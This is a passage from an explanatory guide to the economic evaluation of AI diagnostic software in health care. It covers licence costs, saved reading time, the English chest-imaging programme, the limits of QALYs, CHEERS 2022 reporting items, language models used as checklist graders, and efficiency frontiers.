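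The annual share of one-off costs also depends on how long the hospital uses the product. If integration and training cost £30,000, they add £6,000 a year over five years of use but £15,000 a year over two. Use may end early. One English trust had to stop using its chest software because the supplier went bankrupt, according to the Nuffield Trust's *Evaluation of AI in chest diagnostics* (2026), an interview with three of the researchers who studied the English programme.

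Delays have a similar effect if the licence runs from the date of signing. *A third of hospital trusts not yet using AI tools* (Tanner, 2025) reports that 23 of the 66 trusts in that programme still had no working system 18 months after contracting was due to finish. One manager told Ramsay and colleagues that slow deployment was the biggest risk with a two-year contract. A hospital that goes live halfway through such a contract pays twice the planned licence cost for each scan it reads.

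A hospital can spread the licence fee further by using one platform for several tasks, such as finding lung cancer, spotting fractures and checking the position of feeding tubes. Ramsay and colleagues suggest that this would make AI more likely to be cost-effective. It could, but the way an analyst divides the fee can mislead. Suppose the small hospital also runs 4,000 fracture scans through the platform and divides the fee by the number of scans. The chest scans' share falls to £10,000, and their ICER falls to about £11,960. If the fracture software does not benefit patients, the hospital is still losing £14,175 a year. It is safer to compare the whole fee with the combined benefit of all the platform's uses.

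Snowsill describes a related problem with tests that select patients for a particular drug. When one test can select patients for several drugs and a health system assesses the drugs separately, each assessment includes the cost of the test until the system agrees to pay for one of the drugs. Assessments of later drugs treat the test as free. Snowsill proposes comparing all the treatments in a single analysis.

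### When saved time is worth money

Suppose a reader in the running example takes three minutes to report a scan, and AI reduces this to two. Over 10,000 scans a year, that frees 167 hours. At £60 an hour, the time is worth £10,000, a fifth of the licence cost. The hospital may gain much less than that, depending on how the freed time is used.

AI produces a cash saving if the hospital pays less as a result, for example by cutting overtime or sending fewer scans to an outside company. One trust in the English evaluation outsources much of its reading of chest images. If AI only helps the outside company's readers work faster, the company keeps the saving until the trust negotiates a lower price.

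More often, the hospital employs the same radiologists at the same salaries, and they use the time saved to report other scans. An economic evaluation can count this time, usually at the wage rate as a proxy for the value of the other work. The time may be worth more than the wage in a hospital with a long queue of urgent scans, and less in one with no queue. A budget impact analysis should leave it out, because the payer's spending does not fall.

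Time saved by AI sometimes neither reduces spending nor lets staff handle more cases. Minutes saved between cases may each be too short to use, or readers may spend them checking the software's marks. If patients still wait just as long for their next examination, faster reading may not increase the number diagnosed.

In Hill and Roadevin's screening model, an AI reading costs about a quarter as much as a human one. By a rough calculation that ignores any change in recalls, replacing a human reader covers the cost of the AI if the programme can use at least 24% of the freed time, either to save money or to add capacity. That seems achievable in a service short of radiologists.

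Hospitals often can't tell how much time they have saved. Ramsay and colleagues found that imaging systems do not record when a reader starts a report, so hospitals have to ask staff for estimates or work from the number of reports completed per hour. The systems do record turnaround time, but this includes the hours a scan spends in the queue, so it is a poor measure of how long anyone worked on the scan.

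It also matters who gets the saving, because a test can be good value for the NHS but leave the department that buys it worse off. Earlier diagnosis may reduce the cost of cancer treatment, for example, but the imaging department that pays for the software does not receive that money. Anna Barnes, who runs an AI evaluation at Guy's and St Thomas's in London, told a conference covered by AuntMinnieEurope that a hospital finance director needs to know which budget line each cost and saving falls on.

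### AI for chest scans in England

In June 2023, NHS England announced a £21 million fund to introduce AI for chest X-rays and CT scans, an average of about £318,000 for each of the 66 participating trusts. The software mostly highlighted suspicious images or moved them up the queue, and humans made all the clinical decisions.

In *Implementation, Experiences, Impact, and Costs of Artificial Intelligence in Chest Diagnostics*, Ramsay, Sherlaw-Johnson and colleagues (2025) planned to evaluate the programme using a decision tree of the lung cancer pathway, with a lifetime horizon and the costs of the NHS and social care. In the model, patients with false positives would have further tests before a team of specialists ruled out cancer, while those with false negatives would return later with more advanced cancer. The researchers would compare hospitals using AI with the same hospitals before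 they had it and with hospitals that had not adopted it.

Two features of the plan limit how useful the results are to other hospitals. Suppliers' prices are commercially sensitive, so the researchers could use only averages across suppliers, and a trust cannot check whether its own quote would give the same result. The model also excluded the costs and benefits of finding anything other than lung cancer, although a chest X-ray can reveal many other conditions.

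Kevin Herbert, one of the researchers, said in the Nuffield Trust interview in March 2026 that overall costs were lower with AI than in the period just before it, and that health outcomes were better, but the gain in QALYs was negligible. He said that setting up the software cost a radiology department a fairly modest amount, but he did not give figures. He added that the data on set-up costs had notable gaps because hospitals had reported them after the event.

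Those gaps make AI look cheaper than it was. Trusts moved data managers, IT specialists and sometimes clinicians into project management, on top of or instead of their normal work. Some had never run a project like this, which in some cases delayed the launch. If a trust did not record their hours, the evaluation could not count those hours.

Because there was almost no gain in health, the case for AI here depends on the saving, and a before-and-after comparison is weak evidence of a saving. Many of the hospitals were working through backlogs, and some had changed their reporting codes or computer systems at about the same time as they introduced AI. Follow-up increased in some trusts and decreased in others, and outcomes were better where there was no serious shortage of CT capacity. The evaluation is some evidence that AI did not raise costs overall, but a trust with long waits for CT should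 not expect the same result.

Meanwhile, the government announced another £20 million in June 2026 to bring AI for chest X-rays to every trust in England by 2029, according to Digital Health's *Govt pledges £20m to roll out AI X-ray tools across NHS* (2026).

### Why cost per solved case is not enough

Some AI research reports costs without evaluating value. In Microsoft's 2025 sequential diagnosis benchmark, language models and doctors worked through difficult published cases step by step. They could ask questions and order tests, and the price of each test was added to a bill. The researchers reported how many cases each solved and the average bill. The average bill is a useful measure of whether a model orders tests wastefully, which accuracy alone would not reveal. But the benchmark is not an economic evaluation, because it leaves out costs after the diagnosis and the diagnosis's effect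 on the patient.

Dividing the total cost by the number of solved cases can favour the wrong option. Suppose one approach costs £1,000 a patient and solves 50 cases in 100, and another costs £1,800 and solves 80. The first costs less per solved case (£2,000 against £2,250), but the second solves 30 more cases at about £2,670 for each extra case. That may well be worth paying for a treatable cancer, while even £2,000 may not be worth paying for a disease that nobody can treat.

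Likewise, in the running example, the software and the false alarms cost £107,000, or £2,675 for each of the 40 extra cases found. That figure would be the same whether finding a case gained the patient half a QALY or nothing. A set of difficult published cases also contains few, if any, healthy people, so researchers cannot use it to estimate how much a model would cause an ordinary clinic to spend on them.

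Lucy Gregory, a health economist at the consultancy Hardian Health, has proposed "cost per correct diagnosis" as a replacement for cost per QALY in radiology. Its appeal is practical, since it reflects both accuracy and the number of patients without requiring years of follow-up. The measure works well for comparing two ways of making the same diagnosis in the same patients, when the errors are of the same kind.

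Comparing costs with the number of correct diagnoses fails when a test trades one kind of error for another, because it treats a missed case and a false alarm as equally bad. In the running example, a missed case is about 32 times worse. Readers alone correctly classify 8,950 people, counting both the ill people they flag and the healthy people they clear. Readers with AI correctly classify only 8,800 and cost more, so by this measure the hospital should reject the software, even though its net monetary benefit is £308,250.

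### What QALYs miss

QALYs have a different weakness: anything brief counts for very little, however unpleasant it is.

Snowsill illustrates this with a test so unpleasant that the patient spends an hour in a state worse than death, with a utility of −0.865, the lowest in Indonesia's version of the EQ-5D. The accepted manuscript gives the loss as 0.00032 QALYs, worth $15.97 at $50,000 per QALY, but those figures correspond to an hour and a half. For one hour, the loss from full health is about 0.00021 QALYs, or $10.64. Many people would pay far more than either amount to avoid the worst hour the questionnaire can describe.

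The QALY calculation assumes that a health state is bad in proportion to how long it lasts. Snowsill cites research that found significant violations of this assumption, which suggests that short episodes may matter more to people than QALYs imply. One alternative is to ask people what they would pay to avoid the experience. Many policymakers accept QALYs but generally not such valuations, so Snowsill recommends presenting the QALY analysis with willingness to pay as a supplement. The choice of method matters for AI if it lets patients avoid an unpleasant test, such as a biopsy or eye drops that blur their vision for hours.

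#### Time to diagnosis

The same problem arises with waiting for a result. Suppose worry lowers a patient's utility by 0.05 until the result arrives. A four-week wait then reduces the patient's QALYs by about 0.004, worth £96 at £25,000 per QALY, while the loss from a 13-hour wait is worth less than £2.

A faster result can still be valuable because of what it leads to. Snowsill gives the examples of a patient whose condition may deteriorate quickly, a surgical team that must pause an operation until a result arrives, and a test during a consultation that saves a second visit. Van der Pol and colleagues add that diagnosing an infection faster can stop it from spreading to other people. In each case, the analyst should trace how the saved time affects treatment and check that the faster test is at least as accurate.

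An evaluation should measure whether faster reporting leads to earlier diagnosis. LungIMPACT, a randomised trial in five NHS trusts, tested software that flagged abnormal chest X-rays so that radiologists could report them first. The median time to a report fell from 47 hours to 34, according to Clinical Services Journal's *AI-driven technology does not speed up lung cancer diagnosis*, but the time from X-ray to cancer diagnosis did not fall significantly. UCLH (2026), the London hospital trust that led the trial, notes that the trial tested only prioritisation and left the rest of the care pathway unchanged. Patients still had to wait for a CT scan and a clinic appointment, and those waits were much longer than the 13 hours saved. An evaluation that measured only reporting time would have credited the software with a benefit that patients with cancer did not get.

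Woznitza, Smith and colleagues (2026) concluded in *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* that hospitals should not use AI to prioritise X-rays requested by general practitioners. Their trial also points to the possible cost of reviewing disagreements between the software and radiologists' reports. The two disagreed on 28,261 X-rays (30.3%), and expert review found something that needed action in 6,750 of these. A hospital that asked a radiologist to look again at every disagreement would pay for about four reviews for each such finding.

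#### Reassurance and the value of knowing

People may also value a diagnosis for reasons other than its medical use. Zamora and colleagues, whose review had funding from diagnostics companies, distinguish the medical value of a test result from its value for planning and for well-being. For example, someone who learns that they will develop an incurable disease can decide whether to have children or how to arrange their finances, and a negative result can relieve worry.

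The best evidence on how people value diagnostic information comes from Huntington's disease, an inherited and fatal brain disorder. In one study of 135 people at risk, those who took the genetic test felt better afterwards whatever the result, apparently because it ended the uncertainty. But many people evidently prefer not to know. More than 60% of people at risk had said in surveys that they would take the test, yet only 10% to 20% in Canada had done so two decades after it became available. Benefits among those who chose to be tested are therefore a poor guide to how everyone else would feel, including patients whose chest X-rays reveal an unexpected abnormality they never chose to be tested for.

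Snowsill notes that people will pay for a prediction of future disease even if nothing can prevent it, but this does not oblige a health system to pay. Its budget is meant to improve health, and bad news can worsen a patient's mental health. An analyst who adds a separate sum for reassurance to QALYs based on the EQ-5D may also count the same relief twice, because that questionnaire already covers anxiety.

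Counting reassurance does not always favour the more sensitive test. In the running example, AI support means that 40 fewer ill people receive a false all-clear, which is a benefit, but 190 more healthy people are told they may have a disease. If the analysis includes the value of knowing, it should also include the worry this causes them.

### When to list outcomes side by side

A cost-consequence analysis is a better choice when much of a test's value lies in outcomes that QALYs miss. Suppose two AI products are equally accurate, but one gives the result during the visit and the other a week later. If treatment starts at the same time either way, their QALYs will be almost identical, and cost per QALY will not show the main difference between them. The design also suits a test that affects several groups, such as patients, readers and another department whose budget changes.

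Limited evidence is a weaker reason for leaving out QALYs. If nobody knows whether earlier detection improves health, that uncertainty remains when QALYs are omitted, and readers have to guess at a link that a model would have made explicit.

NICE treats cost-utility analysis as the standard for health interventions, but in its guidance for guideline developers it also accepts cost-consequence analysis when important effects fall outside health care. Van der Pol and colleagues want every evaluation of a diagnostic test to include QALYs, or a similar measure, alongside other relevant outcomes. This seems best for most AI tests, because decision-makers cannot tell from a list of outcomes alone whether the money would do more good elsewhere.

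The running example could be laid out like this, with the reading times assumed above.

| Per 10,000 scans | Readers alone | Readers with AI | Difference | Who is affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Costs** | | | | |
| Software | £0 | £50,000 | +£50,000 | Imaging department |
| Examinations after false alarms | £285,000 | £342,000 | +£57,000 | Imaging department and clinics |
| Treatment of cases found | £800,000 | £880,000 | +£80,000 | Treating departments |
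| **Consequences** | | | | |
| Ill people found | 400 | 440 | +40 | Patients |
| Ill people missed | 100 | 60 | −40 | Patients |
| Healthy people flagged | 950 | 1,140 | +190 | Patients |
| Reading time | 500 hours | 333 hours | −167 hours | Readers |
| Time from scan to treatment | Not measured | Not measured | Unknown | Patients |
| Worry after a false alarm | Not measured | Not measured | Unknown | Patients |

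Every row should cover the same patients over the same period, and a real table would also give an uncertainty range for each difference. Reading time is in hours because its value in pounds depends on whether the hospital can use any time saved. The unmeasured outcomes stay in the table because readers may otherwise assume they don't matter. If the analyst adds a row for QALYs, a note should explain that it already includes the effects of detected cases and false alarms.

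Critics object that readers can pick the rows that support their view. A supplier can advertise the 40 extra cases and the 167 hours, and a sceptic can quote the 190 false alarms and the £187,000. Analysts can also be selective when they decide which rows to include.

Choosing the outcomes before seeing the results, ideally with patients and clinicians, solves much of the second problem. It does less to prevent selective quotation, but a complete table makes that easy to expose.

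Defenders also point out that a single ratio contains value judgements too, and that these are harder to see. The running example's net monetary benefit treats one found case as worth about 32 avoided false alarms, but readers cannot tell this from the figure of £308,250. With the table, a committee can see that AI brings just under five extra false alarms for each extra case found and discuss whether that is acceptable. The expert panels on AI in colonoscopy disagreed about this kind of trade-off, and a cost per QALY would not have shown what patients wanted.

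A committee that wants a single ranking can use multicriteria decision analysis, which gives each outcome an explicit weight and adds up the scores. Van der Pol and colleagues suggest it for diseases where data on treatment are too limited for a cost-effectiveness analysis. The weights are opinions, but fixing them before seeing the scores makes it harder to favour a preferred product.

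## What does CHEERS 2022 ask authors to report?

CHEERS 2022 lists 28 items for authors to report, including who had the test, what it replaced and how long the analyst followed the costs. Readers cannot work out these details from the final ICER alone. Husereau and colleagues wrote it on the principle that readers should be able to understand, interpret and replicate any published evaluation. It covers every type of economic evaluation, including plain cost comparisons, but not budget impact analyses. Authors can therefore follow it in full without estimating how much the test would add to a hospital's spending next year.

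### From 24 items to 28

ISPOR, a professional society for health economists, supported both versions of the checklist. Husereau, Drummond and colleagues began work on the first, *Consolidated Health Economic Evaluation Reporting Standards (CHEERS) statement* (2013), by surveying medical editors. Only 55 of 965 replied, but 50 of those said they would use a standard. The team then collected 44 candidate items, mostly from older checklists. A panel from universities, industry, government, journals and clinical practice rated each item's importance, and 24 remained.

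The team meant to review the checklist after five years, but work on the update began only in January 2020. By then, critics had complained that the checklist neglected cost-benefit analysis, and reviewers were using it to score the quality of methods, which was never its purpose. Some researchers had also begun to share their models and involve patients in their studies. A task force of 15 drafted the new version. Seven patient and public representatives commented on it and a second expert panel rated it, but the task force made the final decisions.

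CHEERS 2022 replaces the 2013 version. It adds four items, merges two old ones and splits another, for a total of 28. *Consolidated Health Economic Evaluation Reporting Standards (CHEERS) 2022 Explanation and Elaboration*, the companion guide by Husereau, Drummond and colleagues, explains each item and gives published examples. Authors need the guide because most items are a single sentence and much of the useful advice is in the explanations.

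### The 28 items in groups

| Part of the paper | Items | What authors report | What a reader could not check without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title and abstract | 1–2 | The type of study, the options compared and a structured summary | Whether the study is relevant, and whether its summary matches its results |
| Introduction | 3 | The study question and the decision it should inform | Whether the analysis answers that question |
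| Methods: design | 4–10 | Analysis plan, population, setting, comparators, perspective, time horizon, discount rate | Whether the patients and services resemble the reader's own |
| Methods: outcomes and costs | 11–15 | How the authors chose, measured and valued outcomes and costs, with currency and dates | Whether costs are missing or out of date, and whose preferences lie behind the QALYs |
| Methods: analysis | 16–21 | The model, its assumptions, subgroups, distribution of effects, uncertainty, engagement | Whether the model leaves out a step, such as patients who refuse treatment |
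| Results | 22–25 | All inputs, average costs and outcomes, effects of uncertainty and of engagement | Whether the inputs produce the stated result |
| Discussion | 26 | Findings, limitations, relevance to other settings | Whether the authors considered why the result might not hold elsewhere |
| Funding and interests | 27–28 | Who paid, what role they had, and the authors' interests | Whether anyone who profits from the test influenced the analysis |

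The guide sets a higher standard than the table suggests. In the introduction, for example, authors should name the patients, the setting, the perspective and the alternatives, as well as stating that the study's purpose was to assess the cost-effectiveness of a technology.

Husereau and colleagues ask authors to report average costs and outcomes for each option in the results, both with and without discounting. Authors who report net monetary benefit should state the threshold and its source. Husereau and colleagues also advise against reporting negative ICERs, such as the −5,506 in the Swedish mammography model. Authors should declare at least their financial interests from the past 36 months, because studies have repeatedly found that the conclusions of economic evaluations correlate with who funded them.

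### The items that matter most for tests

**Population and setting.** Readers need to know how patients came to be tested, as well as their age and sex, because prevalence affects how many positive results are false. "Adults having a chest scan" could mean smokers invited for screening or patients coughing blood, and the disease is much more common in the second group. Setting covers features of the health system that could change the result. In a paper on the English chest programme, the waiting time for CT is one of the main things another hospital needs to know.

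**Comparators.** CHEERS 2022 asks authors to describe each option and explain why they chose it. The guide also suggests explaining why they left out any alternative that is more common, cheaper or more effective. "Standard care" is too vague for a reading service because it could mean one reader or two. Suppose the hospital in the running example normally has two readers, who together find 430 of the 500 cases. Comparing AI with a single reader would show a gain of 40 cases, but the hospital would gain only 10. If false alarms rose by the same 190, the net monetary benefit would be −£6,750 instead of £308,250, before counting any saving from dropping the second reader.

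**Time horizon.** If the running example's gain of 0.5 QALYs per case builds up evenly over ten years and all the costs fall in the first year, a one-year horizon includes only a tenth of the gain and raises the ICER from £9,440 to about £103,300 per QALY. Any horizon shorter than about four years would reverse the recommendation at a threshold of £25,000 per QALY. When a model runs beyond the data, the guide suggests also reporting results up to the end of follow-up, so that readers can see how much of the benefit is projected.

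The description of the model should be detailed enough for another researcher to rebuild it, and should list every assumption with its basis. It should preferably include a diagram. For a test, the diagram should continue past the result to treatment, so that readers can see, for example, that everyone who is ill and flagged in the running example receives treatment.

**Heterogeneity** means real differences between groups of patients, as opposed to uncertainty about the average. The guide distinguishes two sources. Groups may start with different risks but benefit equally in relative terms, for example if a disease is more common in older people. The effect itself may also differ, for example if AI software is less accurate on older people's scans. Authors who assume that results are the same for everyone should justify that assumption.

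The 2022 checklist is arguably weaker than its predecessor on subgroup differences. In 2013, authors had to report these differences in their results. Item 18 now covers only the methods for estimating them, and the request to report the results is in the guide's notes on item 23. Authors who work from the one-page checklist could easily miss that request.

Authors report how they analyzed uncertainty under item 20 and how it affected their findings under item 24. They can vary one input at a time and show the results in a tornado diagram, where the longest bar marks the input that changes the result most. In a probabilistic analysis, they draw all the inputs at random from plausible ranges, often thousands of times. A cost-effectiveness acceptability curve then shows how often an option is worth its cost at each threshold.

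These random draws cover only the inputs that the analyst allows to vary. Authors should therefore also test methodological choices, such as the discount rate, and structural assumptions, such as how long an effect lasts. This is especially important for AI in screening, where an assumption about overdiagnosis can affect the result more than statistical error in the test's sensitivity.

### What was new in 2022

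**The analysis plan** (item 4) sets out the analysis in advance. Without one, a reader can't tell whether the authors tried several time horizons or cut-offs and published the most favourable. Clinical trials routinely have such plans for their statistics but not for their economics. The guide cites a survey in which only about 30% of the UK trials units that replied always used one for the economic analysis. Authors only have to report whether a plan exists and where to find it, so they can satisfy the item by saying there was none.

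**Access to the model** is part of item 16, under which authors state whether the model is public and, if so, where to find it. Husereau and colleagues also encourage authors to share an unlocked copy with editors and reviewers, because a written description rarely includes every formula. A reviewer with the kidney test's model, for instance, could have found the correct value for its misprinted prevalence. Suppliers' confidential prices are an obstacle to sharing, but authors could replace them with made-up prices in the shared copy.

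**Distributional effects** (item 19) are how gains and losses differ between groups, for example by income, ethnicity or place of residence. In the running example, all 40 extra cases could be in people who live near the hospital, and the average would be the same. Authors who did not study this should say so.

Two items cover **engagement**. Authors report how they involved patients, the public, clinicians or payers in designing the study (item 21) and what difference it made (item 25). In one of the guide's examples, people with hepatitis C told researchers that they feared infecting others and worried about money and work. The researchers added years spent infected and missed workdays to their model's outcomes. Patients might similarly ask researchers modelling an AI test to count the weeks of worry after a false positive.

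Some members of the expert panel thought that these developments did not need separate items, but the task force kept the items, partly to make authors more aware of the practices. Incomplete reporting under item 25 is therefore much less serious than incomplete reporting of comparators.

### Weak and adequate reporting

The entries below show how authors might report four items for the running example. The details are invented.

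| Item | Weak | Adequate |
|---|---|---|
| Study population (5) | "Patients who had a scan." | "Adults aged 50 to 75 whose general practitioner referred them for a first scan because of symptoms. On the reference standard, 5% had the disease." |
| Comparators (7) | "AI was compared with standard care." | "At present, one radiologist reads each scan. With AI, the same radiologist reads it with the software's marks on screen. The analysis leaves out double reading because the hospital lacks the staff for it." |
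| Time horizon (9) | "The time horizon was appropriate." | "Ten years, because the benefits of treatment build up over that period. Follow-up in the treatment trials ended after three years, and later benefits are projections." |
| Effect of uncertainty (24) | "The results were robust." | "At £25,000 per QALY, the service is not worth its cost if finding a case gains less than 0.19 QALYs, or if fewer than 27% of the extra cases get treatment. A one-year horizon raises the ICER from £9,440 to about £103,300." |

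The adequate entries are only slightly longer, but they let readers check whether the evaluation fits their setting. A screening programme would see from the first that its patients differ from those studied, and a hospital with double reading would see from the second that the comparison does not apply to it.

Even the adequate entries could be wrong, because the reference standard may have missed half the cases of disease or the projected benefits may never appear. CHEERS covers disclosure, so readers still have to judge whether the reference standard and projections are sound. It also has no item for a test's operating point or an AI system's version, which the more specialised checklists in the next two sections cover.

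### Filling in the form

Next to each item, authors should name the section of the paper that contains the information, or write "not applicable" or "not reported" if no section does. *CHEERS 2022 Checklist* (2023), a completed form published with a journal article, instead has crosses and leaves eight items blank, including setting, assumptions, subgroups and study inputs. Readers can't tell whether the blank items did not apply or the authors left the information out. The item on the model has a cross, which suggests that there was a model and that the authors should have reported its inputs.

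### Why a percentage score misleads

Reviewers who summarise many evaluations often give each paper a point per reported item and add up the points. Two sets of reviewers can give the same paper different scores, even though the total looks like a measure of quality. A partly reported item earns half a point in *Economic evidence of alternative formulations and routes of administration* but nothing in *A Comprehensive Analysis Examining the Role of Genetic Influences*. A paper that reports 20 items fully, six partly and two not at all would score 82% under the first rule and 71% under the second.

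Adding up points also treats all items as equally important. One paper might omit both engagement items, and another might omit the comparators and the model's inputs. Both would score 26 out of 28 (93%), but nobody could use the second paper to make a decision.

Labels such as "good" and "excellent" make this problem worse. The review of drug formulations gave one of these ratings to 30 of 38 studies, which many readers will take to mean that the studies were well done. It also found that cost-minimisation analyses scored lower on average (20.9 points) than other types (22.8), and attributed this to less complete reporting. Some of the gap may come from items that do not apply to cost-minimisation analyses, because the scale, as described, has grades for yes, partly and no but none for "not applicable".

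Husereau and colleagues strongly discourage scoring and recommend that reviewers describe how completely each item is reported. *Evaluating the Cost-Effectiveness of Air Pollution Mitigation Strategies* comes closer to this approach. Its reviewers gave each item a number too, but they had a code for items that did not apply and discussed the results study by study. Counting how many papers report a particular item, such as the time horizon, is also reasonable because it does not mix important items with minor ones.

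### Language models as graders

Checking 28 items by hand is slow, so researchers have tried using language models. In *Evaluation of Large Language Model Performance in Assessing Health Economic Study Quality*, Dun, Couperus and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's GPT-4o grade 110 published evaluations on every item except funding and conflicts of interest. They turned each item into a yes-or-no question and had the model support its answer with an explanation and a quotation. Two human reviewers per paper then rated each answer.

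The reviewers' ratings differed on a quarter of the 2,860 answers. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from −0.07 to 0.43 across items. The reviewers were informatics students and faculty, and specialists in health economics might have agreed more often. But the checklist's wording also contributes to the disagreement. Item 9, for example, covers both the time horizon and why it is appropriate, so graders have to decide how to rate a paper that gives only the time horizon.

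Because of these disagreements, Dun and colleagues compared the model with both the harsher and the more lenient reviewer. The model was right in 78% of cases by the harsher rating and 95% by the more lenient one. The paper gives the lower figure as 72%, but that is the share of answers with the top rating, which also required good supporting evidence. Both figures may overstate the model's accuracy, since the reviewers saw its answer before reaching their own conclusions.

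When the model marked an item as reported, it was wrong at most 5% of the time, but when it marked an item as missing, it was wrong 13% of the time by the lenient rating and 51% by the harsher one. It often missed discussions of distributional effects and of the effect of engagement, which authors tend to scatter through a paper. It also did not read supplementary files, where Husereau and colleagues expect authors to put details that don't fit in the article.

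Tests on other checklists found the opposite error. *Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Identify Adherence to CONSORT* (2025), which used the checklist for randomised trials, found that models recognised well-reported items but were unreliable at spotting omissions. *Large language models for automated PRISMA 2020 adherence checking* (2025), on the checklist for systematic reviews, cites an earlier test in which models overestimated compliance by 23% to 30% compared with human experts. An editor therefore can't correct a model's grades by adding or subtracting a few points.

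GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may well make fewer of these mistakes. For now, the safest use is for authors to check their own papers before submission, since they know where the information is and can quickly dismiss a false warning. Even with a better model, it will still be unclear whether a paper complies with a two-part item if it reports only one part. Dun and colleagues suggest splitting such items into separate questions, which would also help human graders.

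## What does guidance written for diagnostic tests add?

CHEERS 2022 applies to any health intervention, from vaccines to surgery, so it has no items specific to tests. Authors who follow it list their model's assumptions, but they can list only the ones they have noticed. An analyst who never thinks about unreadable scans will build a model in which every scan is readable, and may not realise that this is an assumption. The running example makes several such assumptions, including that no scan fails and that the software never reveals a second disease that needs its own care.

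The general wording also suits drugs better than tests. In most drug evaluations, the patients have a known disease and the drug acts on it directly, but the value of a test depends on why the doctor ordered it, which tests came before it and what the doctor does with the result. Authors can fill in the CHEERS items on population and comparators without mentioning any of these factors.

### Eight recommendations

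*Review of health-economic approaches for diagnostic-driven antibiotic use* (Rojas Garcia, González and colleagues, 2020) covers 129 evaluations of tests for infectious diseases. Most used decision trees, and many had a time horizon of less than a year or did not report one. Van der Pol and colleagues, who had all worked on that review, turned the gaps they had found into eight recommendations, four on designing an evaluation and four on reporting it.

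| Topic | What they recommend | Design or reporting |
|---|---|---|
| Target population | Describe patients' symptoms, and state whether the test is for screening, diagnosis or monitoring | Reporting |
| Setting and location | State where the clinician works and where the test takes place | Reporting |
| Comparators | Describe the whole diagnostic algorithm, from the decision to test to the treatment options | Reporting |
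| Time horizon | Follow costs and effects for as long as evaluations of the treatment usually do | Design |
| Health outcomes | Include QALYs or a similar measure, plus other relevant outcomes | Design |
| Costs | Consider economies of scale | Design |
| Comparing several strategies | Show them on an efficiency frontier | Reporting |
| Affordability | Calculate the budget impact across the care pathway | Design |

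Drug trials usually describe patients by their disease, but when someone has a diagnostic test, their disease is not yet known. Guidance for diagnostic tests therefore emphasises describing patients by their symptoms, along with anything else that might lead a doctor to order the test, such as age, other illnesses or vaccination status. The population is harder to define for genetic tests, because one patient's result can lead to relatives being tested.

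The **setting** matters because patients have often already been selected in some way before the test. Where people need a referral to see a specialist, van der Pol and colleagues regard the general practitioner's decision to refer as a diagnostic step, even if the practitioner runs no tests.

Where a test is done affects both its cost and its benefit. Suppose a laboratory test costs £8 and an equally accurate test in the clinic costs £15, but one patient in ten never comes back for a laboratory result. Among 100 patients, 20 of whom are ill, testing in the clinic costs £700 more and ensures that two more ill people get their result, at £350 each. An evaluation that compared only the two prices would miss this benefit and favour the laboratory test.

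A **diagnostic algorithm** is the sequence of decisions and tests that leads to a diagnosis. Even a single test involves three steps: a clinician decides to use it, the test produces a result, and someone interprets the result and acts on it. Earlier steps change the value of later ones. In the running example, suppose general practitioners began using a blood test before the scan, which ruled out half of the healthy people but also wrongly ruled out a tenth of the ill ones. The hospital would then scan 5,200 people instead of 10,000, and 8.7% of them would have the disease instead of 5%. If the accuracy of the readers and the AI stayed the same, the ICER for adding AI would fall from £9,440 to about £7,070 per QALY.

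Describing the care pathway seems easier than explaining what the test is supposed to achieve. Dinnes, Davenport and colleagues (2025), in *Methodological review reveals essential gaps and inconsistencies in clinical claims*, examined 50 review questions from 45 HTA reports on tests. All but one described where the test would fit into care, but only 28 made its claimed benefits and harms easy to identify. Just over half lacked an outcome for at least one way the test might affect patients, usually through the speed of diagnosis or confidence in it. A report on AI would have this problem if it described faster diagnosis as a benefit but planned to measure only accuracy.

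### Recommendations on design

A **time horizon** as long as the treatment's can complicate a model, especially if the speed of diagnosis also matters. For example, researchers who evaluated tuberculosis tests in Tanzania combined a discrete event simulation with a model of how the disease spreads. Van der Pol and colleagues accept that limited data may force an analyst to model only the short term or only the long term, but they want the analyst to explain that choice.

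For **health outcomes**, they recommend QALYs or disability-adjusted life-years (DALYs), which count the healthy life lost to illness and early death. Evaluations of tests often count correct diagnoses or antibiotic prescriptions instead. Van der Pol and colleagues hoped new European rules would lead to better data. The rules bring an estimated 85% of laboratory-type tests under an independent body's oversight, up from 20%.

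They also suggest outcomes that QALYs may miss. One is real option value, the benefit of keeping future choices open. For example, a test that helps doctors prescribe antibiotics only when needed makes untreatable infections less likely in future. Researchers have not settled how to measure such benefits. Several test makers, including Abbott and bioMérieux, helped fund this work, and adding hard-to-measure benefits will usually make a test look better. Reporting these benefits separately from the QALYs is therefore safer.

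An earlier section showed that a flat licence fee can make the same software good value in a large hospital and poor value in a small one. Van der Pol and colleagues advise analysts who consider such **economies of scale** to account for other diseases for which a hospital uses the same equipment, and for any limits on how far the service can grow.

**Budget impact** is the one topic on their list for which they found no matching CHEERS recommendation. It can be large when a test replaces clinical judgement, because judgement has no testing cost. Analysts should include the whole pathway, because the test may be a small part of the total cost. If 50 hospitals like the one in the running example adopted the AI, spending would rise by £9.35 million a year, of which only £2.5 million would be for software. Who pays also matters, because fewer patients may take a test they have to pay for themselves,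 however cost-effective it is.

### Comparing strategies on an efficiency frontier

A hospital with several options can make the wrong choice if it compares each one only with current practice. Suppose the hospital in the running example could add a blood test, a repeat scan, AI, or both AI and a blood test. The costs and QALYs below are per 10,000 patients and relative to readers alone.

| Strategy | Extra cost | Extra QALYs | Cost per QALY compared with readers alone | ICER |
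|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readers alone | £0 | 0 | – | – |
| Readers and a blood test | £150,000 | 10 | £15,000 | Extendedly dominated |
| Readers and a repeat scan | £232,000 | 16 | £14,500 | Dominated |
| Readers with AI | £187,000 | 19.81 | £9,440 | £9,440 |
| Readers with AI and a blood test | £317,000 | 24 | £13,210 | £31,030 |

Compared with readers alone, all four alternatives cost well under £25,000 per QALY, so the hospital could use those figures to justify any of them. But the repeat scan costs £45,000 more than AI and yields fewer QALYs, so AI dominates it.

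No single option dominates the blood test, because AI costs £37,000 more. But AI also gains another 9.81 QALYs, at about £3,770 each. A hospital willing to pay £15,000 per QALY for the blood test should also be willing to pay £3,770 per QALY for the additional gain from AI. The blood test alone is therefore not the best choice at any threshold, which is called **extended dominance**. A mixture of the other options also beats the blood test. If the hospital paid for AI by the scan and used it on 51% of scans, it would gain 10.1 QALYs for about £95,400.

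After excluding those two strategies, the analyst compares each remaining option with the next cheapest. Adding a blood test to AI costs another £130,000 and gains 4.19 QALYs, or about £31,030 per QALY. At a threshold of £25,000, the hospital should choose AI without the blood test. At £35,000, it should choose both. The Singapore mammography evaluation described earlier did not include this step.

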